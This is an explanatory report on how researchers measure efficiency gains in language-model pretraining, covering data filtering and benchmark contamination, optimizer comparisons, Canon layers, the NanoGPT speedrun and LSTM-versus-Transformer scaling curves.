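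Patel and Han also gave GPT-2 advantages it lacked in 2019. They searched for a good learning rate and gave each model recipe its best balance of parameters and tokens. Their comparison therefore excludes gains from the discovery of compute-optimal training. It also excludes gains from better tokenizers. However, limited tuning of the other settings may have held some recipes back, and the GPT-3 version had bursts of instability when training on the Pile. Patel and Han expect the true uncertainty in the model gains to be larger than their error bars.

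OpenWebText's small size probably didn't inflate the data gain by forcing models to repeat text. The 5.8 billion tokens needed at 1e19 FLOP fit within the corpus, and repetition would begin only if the optimal ratio at that budget were above about 49 tokens per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run would exhaust OpenWebText at 2.4e19 FLOP, just above the largest budget. The 12× gain therefore comes almost entirely from the kind of text in the newer corpora, and almost none of it comes from their much greater size, which large models need.

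### Data filters and benchmarks

Training a classifier to find good text requires examples of good text, which researchers often choose by their effect on model performance. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a technical report, describes this process for Ultra-FineWeb's classifier. The developers tested candidate sets of text and used the ones that significantly improved trained models as positive examples. These included textbook-style writing by language models and two collections of questions or instructions with answers, OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 (posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations). The classifier is small and fast. According to *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025), it was trained on 600,000 samples, half positive and half negative, and can sort 15 trillion tokens without a GPU.

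A filter built this way may favor text that resembles benchmark questions. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, tested several classifiers for this by hiding 35 benchmark questions with their answers among 99,965 ordinary web documents and ranking them all with each classifier. The classifier behind DCLM-Baseline, another filtered web corpus, put every hidden question from MMLU and the mathematics test GSM8K in the top 5%. A filter that keeps only that top 5% would make any such questions already on the web about 20 times as common in the training data. Ultra-FineWeb's classifier may have a similar preference, because both classifiers used OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 as positive examples. *Gaperon*'s own classifier, which scores text on general qualities such as accuracy and clarity, didn't noticeably favor the hidden questions.

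The filtered corpora contain actual test questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a search tool for very large text collections, found that DCLM-Baseline contains about 28% of MMLU's entries and 32% to 33% of those in the two ARC tests. Most benchmarks had fewer matches in the older Pile. All three tests are part of OLMES.

Finding a benchmark question in the training data doesn't show that its presence raised the score. *Gaperon* found that models, including those trained on other data, did better on the MMLU questions that appear in OLMo 2's training data, which suggests that some of those questions are easier. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper that introduced DCLM-Baseline, found no clear relation between how contaminated a test was and the effect of removing the contaminated questions.

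The larger concern is that training data can make a model familiar with a type of question, which removing exact copies doesn't fix. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), Apple researchers ranked web documents by their similarity to practice questions from ten benchmarks, six of which are also in OLMES, and trained models on the top tenth. This gave a 4.7× gain over the web text without this filter, and gains of 1.8× and 2.5× over DCLM-Baseline's filter on two collections of web text. Removing overlaps with the test questions hardly changed the scores.

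The gain varied widely between tests. On one of the two collections, it was 10.4× over no filter for ARC-Easy, 5.2× for MMLU and 1.8× for WinoGrande. On 39 other benchmarks, the targeted model averaged 44.2, behind the 46.3 of a model trained with DCLM-Baseline's filter, so changing the tests turned an efficiency gain of about 2× into a deficit. Because the targeting was deliberate, this result shows how large the effect can get but is less informative about how much of the 12× comes from it.

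Other results suggest that filters do more than prepare models for particular tests. When the Apple researchers instead chose documents by their similarity to the 39 other benchmarks, the models still did at least as well on the original ten as models trained with DCLM-Baseline's filter. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that text selected by a quality classifier was sometimes better for training than the examples the classifier had learned to recognize. Its explanation is that the filter works largely by removing bad text.

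The 12× gain is therefore best read as a gain on English question-answering tests. Patel and Han expect very different numbers from tests of coding or problem-solving, where training on other kinds of data would help more.

### What might change in larger models

Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models. A small model can't store much, so its training text has to be well chosen, while a large one can learn from good text mixed with a lot of poor text. Heavy filtering also leaves less text. They estimate that developers train leading models on up to 100 times the compute-optimal amount of text, and repeating a small, clean corpus dozens of times works worse than using a larger, messier one.

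The best evidence for this comes from Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. They then trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text as often as it helped. For models with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered text seemed unlikely ever to catch up with four of the five filtered versions. For models with 330 million or more, the unfiltered text eventually gave the lowest loss on three other collections of text. Large models could even learn from documents whose words were in random order.

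The amount of training needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text grew quickly with the size of the sample. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, but about ten passes over a 10-billion-token sample. From this trend, Mohri and colleagues project that a full archive of 240 trillion tokens would outperform its RefinedWeb version, the second most heavily filtered of the five, at around 1e30 FLOP. They estimate that the largest current pretraining runs use around 5e26 FLOP, about 2,000 times less, and expect filtering to remain important while compute is scarce. Their work supports the direction of Patel and Han's caveat, but it doesn't suggest that filtering has already stopped helping.

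The Apple experiments point to a gradual change. The best share of text to keep rose from 3% at 1e20 FLOP to 30% at 1e23. If the share keeps growing with the fourth root of compute, as in the fitted rule, it would reach 100% at about 4e25 FLOP, although the researchers doubt that the rule holds that far. The share rose much more slowly when they kept the model size fixed and trained for longer, as companies often do.

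Filtering still helped in their largest runs, which used 6e22 FLOP, or 6,000 times Patel and Han's largest budget. A model trained with DCLM-Baseline's filter averaged 64.8 on the ten tests, compared with 63.3 for a model trained on the same collection without the filter. Most of that lead came from MMLU, where the filtered model scored 63.1 and the unfiltered one 54.6. The two models scored almost the same on HellaSwag.

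Small experiments probably also undervalue model research. Patel and Han think its main contribution was to make larger runs possible, an argument Millidge had developed a month earlier in *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026). One example is QK-norm, which OLMo 2 uses. Attention compares tokens by calculating scores, which in large models can grow until training becomes unstable. QK-norm rescales the inputs to these scores. Millidge writes that this has little effect on loss in small models but is vital in large ones.

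Another example is the mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token, so developers can add parameters without a matching rise in compute per token. According to Millidge, the largest conventional models have hundreds of billions of parameters, while the largest mixture-of-experts models have about 10 trillion.

Millidge suspects that most such limits begin as small inefficiencies and get worse with scale, until a model can't grow any further. If so, a test at 1e19 FLOP would detect only the beginning of the benefit. Where an old recipe can't train a large model at all, the gain is undefined. Some improvements don't show up at any scale in this kind of experiment. Grouped-query attention, used in Meta's Llama 3, reduces the memory needed to run a model, which makes long texts practical, but it isn't meant to lower the compute needed for training.

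For the largest models, then, data probably accounts for less of the gain from published recipes and web corpora than the two thirds that Patel and Han's figures imply. Their experiment also leaves out data that companies now pay for, including text written by human experts or generated by models, which could raise data's share again.

### Millidge's argument and its critics

In 2025, Millidge argued for the importance of data, largely from experience in the field. Millidge expects that a model as large as GPT-4, trained on a GPT-3-style dataset expanded to the necessary size, would do much worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark. No company has released such a model, so, Millidge argues, observers credit scale or algorithms with improvements that came from the data. Millidge also points to how rapidly models have improved at a fixed size and compute budget, and to how much AI companies spend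 on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply expert-written and labelled examples, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI companies as far as Millidge could tell.

Millidge compares a model trained on data close to the tested tasks to a student raised entirely to pass one exam, and guesses that Llama 2 would still do better than the later Qwen3 on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008. If so, better data raises scores partly because the filters select text that suits the benchmarks, and a test of other knowledge could show much less progress.

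Patel and Han's results support Millidge's prediction that data would matter more. They don't support the stronger claim that better data "utterly dwarfed" most algorithmic improvements, because model changes account for roughly a third of the gain even at a scale where some of their benefit doesn't appear. The experiment also tests a narrower idea of data, since most of its corpora are selections from Common Crawl, while Millidge included synthetic problems, expert demonstrations and practice environments for reinforcement learning.

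A post on the forum LessWrong, *we run out of data in 2028-2031*, used Millidge's argument to predict slower progress. Readers raised several objections, including that better data still count as progress. Companies can identify a skill their models lack, pay for data that teach it and repeat the process, so the importance of data doesn't by itself imply a slowdown.

Another objection concerned the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, which the post had taken as support. The researchers held the data fixed and estimated a total gain of 6,930× between 2012 and 2023. An extrapolation from Ho and colleagues gives 22,000× for the same period, which leaves a factor of only about 3 for data and everything else. The reader who raised this objection also noted that both figures are based on loss, and that better data may mainly improve performance on practical tasks. A factor of 3 over eleven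 years, measured by loss, can therefore be consistent with Patel and Han's 12× over six years, measured by benchmark scores.

A coauthor of the Gundlach study replied that the team had never claimed that data account for the remaining gap, or that its results explain broader improvements in capability. The coauthor personally thought that many specific changes had produced many specific improvements, which are hard to add up in the same units. The post's author then withdrew the original reading of the study.

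## Comparisons that change one part of the recipe

Patel and Han swapped whole model recipes and whole corpora, so their results don't show which design change or data filter produced the gains. Researchers who work on individual components usually train a reference model, then train a second model with only one component changed. Since the two runs can share their data, tokenizer and evaluation software, many sources of error cancel out. A pair of runs also takes much less compute than a grid of recipes and corpora, so researchers can train larger models. Some of these tests have used about 4.8e22 FLOP per run, nearly 5,000 times Patel and Han's largest budget.

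However, the result holds only when the rest of the recipe stays the same, because the gains from different components can overlap. Patel and Han's model and data gains may overlap in this way.

### What "equal compute" has to specify

The usual estimate of training compute, 6 × N × D, can be wrong by more than the gain a researcher is trying to measure. The error is clearest for mixture-of-experts models, where N should be the number of active parameters (those that process a given token), not the total. Marin 535B-A23B, an open model mentioned in *Physics of Language Models*, has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active. Training it takes about 1.4e11 FLOP per token, and using the total would make that estimate 23 times too high. A conventional model with 23 billion parameters would need about the same compute but far less memory, and a comparison in FLOP doesn't count that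 difference.

Embedding parameters cause a smaller error. Looking up a token in the input table takes almost no arithmetic, but the output layer multiplies by a table of the same size to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *Physics of Language Models* used a 32,000-token vocabulary for its 1.3-billion-parameter models because Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens would have added about 394 million parameters, half of them in each table. Including both tables in N would overstate the extra compute about twofold, and excluding both would miss it.

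The attention operations that the estimate omits can matter more. In training, they add roughly 6 × L × n × d operations per token, where L is the number of layers, n is the number of tokens the model processes at once and d is the width of the network. The models in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) have 32 layers and were trained on texts of 4,096 tokens. For the smallest model, with 130 million parameters and a width of 512, the omitted operations add about 50% to the usual estimate. For the largest, with 1.2 billion parameters and a width of 1,536, they add about 17%. The error cancels when both models have the same size and design, but not in a scaling curve drawn through several sizes or in a test of a new kind of attention.

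Recipes given equal compute can also differ in how they divide it between parameters and tokens. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the best ratio on one web corpus was 9.6 tokens per parameter with the Adam optimizer and 7.4 with Muon, a faster optimizer. Using the same ratio for both puts at least one of them at a slight disadvantage.

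The learning-rate schedule also affects these comparisons. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and the loss falls quickly as they do. A model saved halfway through a long run therefore does worse than one whose run was planned to end at that point. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times while the learning rate falls, so the optimizer with the lower loss partway through may not have the lower loss at the end. They recommend comparing only finished runs.

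Two runs with identical FLOP may take different amounts of time because some operations use the hardware less fully. Qiu and colleagues count the arithmetic in the forward and backward passes but leave out the optimizer's calculations. Wen and colleagues compare optimizers by tokens, and cite evidence that a good implementation keeps the added time per step below 10%. A 10% overhead is small compared with a 1.4× gain, but it would cancel the time saved by a recipe that needs 1.1 times fewer tokens.

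### Web corpora under a fixed training recipe

*DataComp-LM* (2024) set up a contest in which participants changed only the training data. The organizers supplied 240 trillion tokens of web text from Common Crawl, and participants chose what to keep. They trained standard models with standard settings, at sizes from about 400 million to 7 billion parameters, and scored them on 53 tests. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from the organizers' own filtered corpus, averaged about as well on those tests as Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 6.6 times less compute.

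That figure overstates the gain from the data. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 1,900 per parameter, compared with about 370 for the DataComp-LM model. Small models learn slowly after so many tokens, so Llama 3 8B could probably have come close to its final score with much less compute. The two models also differ in ways other than their data.

Nvidia later ran a cleaner comparison, which *Physics of Language Models* cites, by training 8-billion-parameter models on one trillion tokens from each of three corpora. The average score on ten tests was 53.2 for FineWeb-Edu, 57.0 for DCLM-Baseline, and 60.1 for the high-quality part of Nvidia's own Nemotron-CC. Nemotron-CC combines filtering with rewriting, in which a language model rephrases web pages so that the same facts appear in several forms. The training budget doesn't include the compute used for rewriting.

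Other runs in *Physics of Language Models* give a rough conversion from benchmark points to compute. Its standard Transformers, all trained on one trillion tokens, averaged 57.7 on a similar set of 13 tests with 1.3 billion parameters and 66.9 with 8 billion, a gain of about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute. At this rate, Nemotron-CC's 6.9-point lead over FineWeb-Edu corresponds to nearly 4× the compute, and its 3.1-point lead over DCLM-Baseline corresponds to 1.8×. All three corpora are heavily selected, so the gap to unfiltered web text would be larger. The rate comes from a different set of tests and different training runs, so the true multipliers could easily be half or twice as large.

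A 7-point difference between corpora also matters for architecture research. If a new design is introduced with new training data, a careless researcher can attribute the whole improvement to the design.

### Optimizers and undertuned baselines

The standard optimizer for language models is AdamW, a version of Adam. It adjusts each weight separately, based on how the loss has recently changed with that weight. Newer matrix-based optimizers, such as Muon and Soap, treat a layer's weights as a grid and adjust them together. Developers of new optimizers have typically claimed training speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW, yet most companies kept using it.

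Wen and colleagues suspected that the AdamW runs in these comparisons had poor settings. Many papers had copied their baseline from GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that tuning the learning rate alone made that baseline up to twice as fast for a model with about 100 million parameters. A new optimizer with no real advantage would therefore have appeared to give a gain of up to 2× if its developers had tuned its learning rate but not the baseline's.

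Using the same settings for both optimizers isn't fair either, because each has its own best values. For example, the best value for weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, was about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for Lion, a similar optimizer.

To remove this error, Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten alternatives equally thoroughly. They varied one setting at a time over a range of values, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until nothing helped. In one example, doubling the warm-up period (the early steps in which the learning rate rises) and halving the batch size cut AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263. That looks negligible, but loss changes so slowly with compute that small improvements are worth a lot. Qiu and colleagues give the rule

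change in compute (%) ≈ change in loss (%) / α

where α is the exponent of the scaling curve. With α at 0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to about 40% of the compute, and the 1.1% improvement in the example corresponds to about 21%.

Wen and colleagues then converted losses into speed-ups. For each model size, they fitted AdamW's loss to the curve

L(D) = a × D^(−b) + c

where D is the number of training tokens and a, b and c are constants. The speed-up is the number of tokens AdamW would need to match another optimizer's loss, divided by the number that optimizer used. Since the model size is the same, the ratio of tokens is also the ratio of compute.

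No optimizer gained more than about 1.4×. Optimizers that adjust weights one by one, as AdamW does, averaged less than 1.2×, and matrix-based optimizers gained about 1.3× for models with up to 520 million parameters. At 1.2 billion parameters, the gain from Muon and Soap fell to about 1.1×. This gain did not lead to higher benchmark scores, with AdamW averaging 67.2 on ten tests and Muon 67.0. Wen and colleagues extrapolated the trend to 7 billion parameters and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW.

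The ranking also changed with the amount of data. Muon was best when models trained on 20 to 80 tokens per parameter, but Soap and Kron, another matrix-based optimizer, overtook it at 160. Companies often train small models on far more than the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter, so the optimizer that performs best at that ratio may be the wrong choice for those models.

Later work supports the criticism of old baselines but casts doubt on the reported decline in gains with model size. Qiu and colleagues tested Muon, Soap and an older matrix-based optimizer, Shampoo, on similar models with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. All three kept a gain of around 1.4× over a well-tuned AdamW at every size. Unlike the earlier work, they chose settings for the larger models by tuning thoroughly at the smallest size and then scaling the learning rate and weight decay according to rules for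 each optimizer. When they left these settings unscaled, the gains disappeared quickly as the models grew.

Weight decay seems to be an important part of the explanation. In the usual implementation, weights shrink at each step in proportion to the learning rate multiplied by the weight decay. AdamW's best learning rate falls as the network gets wider, so the shrinkage falls too, but Muon's stays roughly constant in most layers, and the shrinkage becomes too strong unless researchers also reduce the weight decay. Wen and colleagues had concluded from their small models that Muon needed a new learning rate at each size but could keep its other settings. At 1.2 billion parameters, they checked their predicted settings with a full search only for AdamW. They may therefore have undertuned Muon in their largest models, as earlier studies had undertuned AdamW.

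*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up by several of the same researchers. It replaced weight decay with Hyperball, a rule that keeps the overall size of each weight matrix and of each update to it constant. Ordinary Muon again gained only about 10% over AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, but Muon with Hyperball gained 20% to 30%, and its lead grew with longer training. At 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, although the researchers had chosen the settings for both runs by hand.

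For models of about a billion parameters, a better optimizer probably saves 10% to 30% of the compute. (A 1.4× gain is a 29% saving.) The claimed 2× gains mostly came from weak baselines. Researchers can't easily test whether any advantage persists in the largest models, because searching for the best settings at that size takes too much compute.

### Canon layers

A later part of *Physics of Language Models* tested an architectural change with similar care. The change was to add Canon layers, which give each token direct access to its nearest neighbors. In a standard Transformer, information moves between tokens only through attention, even between adjacent tokens. A Canon layer adds to each token's internal values a weighted sum of the values at that token and the three before it. Adding these layers at four points in every block increases the number of parameters by at most 0.15%.

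The study consists of 64 training runs on Nemotron-CC, with models of 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters and one or two trillion tokens. Sixteen runs compare ordinary Transformers with Canon versions. The other 48 test linear models, which replace attention with a fixed-size memory so that the computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. An 8-billion-parameter run cost about $100,000, so the study used two or three good learning rates for each model instead of repeating runs with different seeds.

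Transformers with Canon averaged 0.8 to 1.5 points higher on 13 tests than ordinary Transformers, and scored 1.3 to 2.9 points higher on MMLU. At every model size, the worst Canon run had a higher average than the best ordinary run, which is strong evidence that the improvement is real. But the Canon models also used a reduced form of position encoding, the part of the network that represents word order, so the comparison measures the combined effect of both changes.

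The gain is small compared with other differences between training runs. On the ten tests that Nvidia used, Canon added about one point at 8 billion parameters, while the choice of corpus made a difference of nearly seven. The study's ordinary Transformer scored about 62.6 on those tests, 2.5 points more than Nvidia's, even though both were trained on the same corpus with the same number of tokens. A researcher who compared Canon with Nvidia's published score would have measured a lead of 3.5 points, of which only about one came from Canon.

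The study converted the improvement into a compute saving by recording when each Canon model first reached the ordinary Transformer's final MMLU score. The 8-billion-parameter model needed about 28% fewer tokens, the 3-billion-parameter model 32% fewer and the 1.3-billion-parameter model 25% fewer, corresponding to gains of 1.38×, 1.47× and 1.34×.

MMLU scores vary by two or three points between saved versions of a model, so the first crossing could be due to chance. But smoothing the 8-billion-parameter curve changed the estimated saving only slightly, to between 25.5% and 28.1%. The learning-rate schedule probably makes the estimate too low. When the Canon model caught up, its learning rate was still nearly a fifth of its peak, whereas the ordinary model had finished its run. A Canon run planned to end at that point would probably have scored higher.

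The multiplier also depends on how additional compute would be used for the ordinary model. At 1.3 billion parameters, doubling the training data from one to two trillion tokens raised its MMLU score only from 44.5 to 45.5. The Canon model reached 47.0 with one trillion. Extrapolating the ordinary model's curve would therefore give a gain of more than 2×, even though the Canon model needed only 25% fewer tokens to match the ordinary model's score at one trillion. The study treats the comparison between token budgets as illustrative because the longer runs used different batch sizes and learning rates. Still, at more than 700 tokens per parameter, extra data adds very little, so a small improvement in score can look like a large amount of compute. An ordinary model with 3 billion parameters scored 53.2 after one trillion tokens, so increasing the model's size would have been a better use of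 the budget.

The savings in FLOP and in time differ here too. The first implementation of Canon made each training step about 13% slower, which reduced a 30% saving in tokens to a saving of about 20% in time. A faster version, which combines Canon with neighboring operations, makes each step only 2% to 3% slower.

An earlier part of *Physics of Language Models* had tested the same layers on 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, where the effect was generally smaller than the variation between random seeds. The later study used ten times as many tokens and a better corpus, and its results don't show which of these made the effect visible. The earlier experiment was already about 80 times larger than Patel and Han's largest runs, so a small experiment that finds no benefit from a design is weak evidence that the design has none.

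In the linear models, gains from different components overlap. Gated DeltaNet updates its memory in a more elaborate way than gated linear attention, and it averaged up to 1.1 points higher on the 13 tests. With Canon added to both, their averages were within 0.3 points of each other at every size. Most of Gated DeltaNet's advantage seems to come from passing information between neighboring tokens, which Canon also does.

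The average also leaves out an important weakness of the linear models, which is retrieving facts from earlier in the text. With Canon, both of these models scored higher than the Transformers on average, so a multiplier based on those 13 tests would show an efficiency gain. The study then gave the models five people's birth years, mixed with 500 tokens of unrelated text, and asked for one of the years. The Transformers were right at least 99.5% of the time, while the linear models were right 72% to 98% of the time.

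### The NanoGPT speedrun

Controlled studies usually test one idea, or a few, against a fixed baseline. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, instead adds one improvement after another to the same small model. According to a copy of its rules on Ecosyste.ms, contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a network, as quickly as possible, to a loss of 3.28 or less on held-out text from the web corpus FineWeb. The target matches AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters. Because the loss is fixed, the ratio of two record times gives a horizontal gain without a scaling curve, though the gain is in time rather than FLOP.

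METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, classified the 77 NanoGPT speedrun records set between May 2024 and March 2026, when 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record fell to about three minutes by January 2025, stayed close to that until July, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds. The latest time in the table, 77.34 seconds, comes from a post on Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026) page, which credits the record to a group called Recursive.

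| Date | Record | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | 1× |
| January 2025 | about 3 min | 15× |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 min 20 s | 19× |
| March 2026 | 1 min 26 s | 31× |
| June 2026 | 1 min 17 s | 35× |

The 31× speed-up over 22 months is equivalent to 6.5× a year, but this isn't the field's rate of progress, because contestants started from an old design and could draw on years of published research. METR attributes 6.7× of the speed-up to techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0× to existing techniques that contestants adapted, and 1.6× to new ideas. (These multiply to about 32×.) The new ideas alone account for about 1.3× a year. Only one of them, the Muon optimizer, appeared in the first 20 records, but a third of the later records introduced something new.

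Contestants can save time by using fewer operations or by doing the same operations faster. Muon lets the model reach the target loss in fewer training steps. Limiting attention to nearby text in some layers reduces the operations per token. Calculating the output layer with eight-bit numbers doesn't change the number of operations, but it lets the chips perform them faster. Some records involved little machine learning, including one that contestants set by upgrading PyTorch, the software library they used.

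Two analyses cited by METR separate these effects over a longer period, starting from OpenAI's original training of GPT-2 in 2019. Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach both estimate that FLOP efficiency improved by about 1.6× to 1.7× a year, or roughly 27× to 41× over seven years. Their overall figures differ much more. Whitfill estimates that training on fixed hardware became 707 times faster, including the effects of lower-precision numbers and FlashAttention, while Gundlach estimates a 75-fold reduction in cost. Dividing by the FLOP gain leaves a factor of about 17 to 26 for faster use of hardware in Whitfill's estimate and 2 to 3 in Gundlach's. The FLOP rate is therefore the more reliable result, because the two analyses agree on it.

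Comparing dollar costs gives a different figure. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation that training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in early 2026, a fall of about 2.5× a year. Karpathy compared the models by their average score on 22 tests, not by loss. The calculation also uses the rental prices of different chips in different years, so the fall reflects progress in hardware as well as in training.

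It is uncertain how much of the contest's progress would help a company train a large model. METR warns that what works for 124 million parameters may not matter for 100 billion. Muon did transfer, and developers have used it in large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But its advantage in the contest looks larger than in controlled tests. Wen, Dang and colleagues report results from a track of the speedrun that fixes the model and data and counts only training steps. AdamW needed 5,625 steps and tuned Muon needed 3,325, a gain of 1.7×, while the best gain in the 2025 optimizer study was 1.4×. The contest's AdamW figure comes from a single run, and contestants have little reason to keep improving an AdamW entry that can't win.

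The contest can also miss useful ideas. Adding Hyperball to Muon left the step count there at 3,325 and lowered the loss by less than 0.001. In models ten times larger, the same change more than doubled Muon's advantage.

Repeated attempts at one target encourage contestants to find settings that work only for that model, corpus and loss. AI agents have greatly increased the number of attempts. Prime Intellect, a company that ran agents on the optimizer track, released the logs of about 10,000 runs. Its agents were good at searching for settings and combining known methods, but needed new ideas from human contestants to keep improving.

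The public record contains only successes. METR points out that nobody knows how many failed attempts preceded them, so the list doesn't show how much effort each improvement took. In a separate analysis from July, METR (2026) interviewed two frequent contributors and estimated that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, which it valued at $2,400.

Choosing the best of many noisy results can also make progress appear where there is none. METR had several AI models try to improve on a record of 85.56 seconds, spending more than $10,000 in total on chips and model use. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both appeared to make steady progress, but when METR ran their final programs again, neither was faster than the starting point. The improvements from two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, held up in repeat runs but were smaller than they had first appeared.

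## Scaling experiments and gains that grow with compute

A component test at a single model size gives a multiplier only for that size. To see whether a gain changes with compute, researchers train both recipes at many compute budgets and compare the two scaling curves. Gundlach and colleagues used this method to look for the sources of the 22,000× gain that Ho and colleagues' regression implies for 2012 to 2023.

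In small models, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100× of that gain, even after adding estimates from other papers to their own experiments. They argue that most of the rest came from two changes whose benefit grows with compute: replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the Transformer, and dividing compute better between parameters and training tokens.

The 2025 version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper accounted for 6,930×. The latest version, which includes larger LSTMs, accounts for 3,360×, so the unexplained factor has grown from about 3 to about 6.5. Their abstract on the website of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, still gives the older figure.

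### Three kinds of small network

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size internal state as it goes, whereas a Transformer uses attention to look back at earlier tokens directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained three designs:

- The modern Transformer has components that are now common, such as rotary position encoding.
- The retro Transformer returns four of those components to versions close to the original design of 2017.
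- The LSTM has one layer and mostly follows a strong recipe from 2017, just before Transformers took over.

The researchers trained all the models on C4, using GPT-2's tokenizer and sequences of 128 tokens. The Transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs between 1.6 and 20.5 million. Each run used 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual compute-optimal amount. Each scaling curve followed the lowest loss that any model of that design reached at each level of compute. Stopping runs too early would therefore have distorted the curve, but extra training did no harm. The researchers counted operations with profiling software instead of estimating them as 6 × parameters × training tokens.

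For each design, they tried eight learning rates at each of 11 network widths, training each run on 5% of the compute-optimal number of tokens, and fitted a rule for how the best rate changes with size. They also removed dropout from the LSTM recipe. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and developers in 2017 used it to stop LSTMs from memorizing small datasets. It had little benefit with plenty of web text, and removing it cut one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Adding a second layer made the LSTM worse at every size.

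### Overlap between components

The single-component tests used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues reverted one component at a time and measured how much compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. That is an easy target, equivalent to a perplexity of about 200.

| Component | Older version | Newer version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
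| Activation function (the nonlinear step in each layer) | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Position encoding | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44× |
| Place where the network rescales its values | After each operation | Before it | 1.87× |
| Method of rescaling | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Inverse square root | Cosine | under 1.05× |
| Optimizer | SGD | AdamW | 1.67× |

Every component gave a gain of less than 2×. The optimizer result depended heavily on the settings for SGD (stochastic gradient descent), the simplest optimizer, which uses one learning rate for all the weights. SGD did very badly with batches of more than 128 passages and became competitive only with the small batches and high momentum that another research group had recommended. A test that tuned SGD less carefully would have shown a much larger gain for AdamW. Gundlach and colleagues also found that papers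 introducing a component usually report a larger gain for it than later papers that include it in a comparison.

The combined gains were smaller than the product of the separate gains. Multiplying the gains from the single tests predicts a 3.55× gain from the four components reverted in the retro Transformer, but the fitted curves of the modern and retro Transformers were only 1.33× apart. The whole change from the LSTM to the modern Transformer gave a 7.9× gain, compared with the 21.7× predicted by multiplying the separate gains. These two shortfalls are one result, because the second prediction includes the same 3.55×.

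Gundlach and colleagues compare the tests of single components to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would perform worse than it did in a Model T because the rest of the car no longer suits it, so an engineer would overestimate how much engines have improved. Similarly, the components of the modern recipe may rely on one another, so removing just one may do more damage than its absence did in 2017.

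The size of the overlap is uncertain, however. When the researchers compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the modern Transformer's gain over the retro one was 2.7×, much closer to the predicted 3.55×.

### Two curves with different slopes

The modern Transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM was larger at lower target losses. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

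Power laws with different exponents produce this pattern. Gundlach and colleagues subtract 1.9 from every loss, their estimate of the floor that no model can get below, so the two targets become 3.4 and 2.5. They then fit these curves, where C is training compute in FLOP:

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Modern Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute rises. Each tenfold increase cuts the part of the loss above the floor by about 19% for the Transformer and 14% for the LSTM. In general, suppose that the old recipe follows A × C^(−a) and the new one B × C^(−b). If the new recipe uses compute C, setting the two losses equal gives the compute the old recipe would need, and dividing that by C gives

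gain = (A / B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every budget. With 0.067 and 0.093, the power is about 0.39, so each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its gain by about 2.4. The modern Transformer needed roughly 27 times as much compute to reach 4.4 as to reach 5.3, so its gain should grow by a factor of 27^0.39, or 3.6. This almost exactly matches the increase from 7.9× to 29×.

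Small differences in the exponent therefore lead to very large gains after several tenfold increases in compute. Giving a Transformer ten times the compute raises its effective compute, measured in LSTM terms, by a factor of about 24, because its gain over the LSTM also grows with the budget.

Most of the other changes barely changed the slope. The retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093, and training with SGD instead of AdamW also had little effect.

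### From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's

A gain can also grow with compute without one power law simply being steeper than another. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models, and their rule amounts to

N = 3.6e-6 × C^0.73 and D = 4.6e4 × C^0.27

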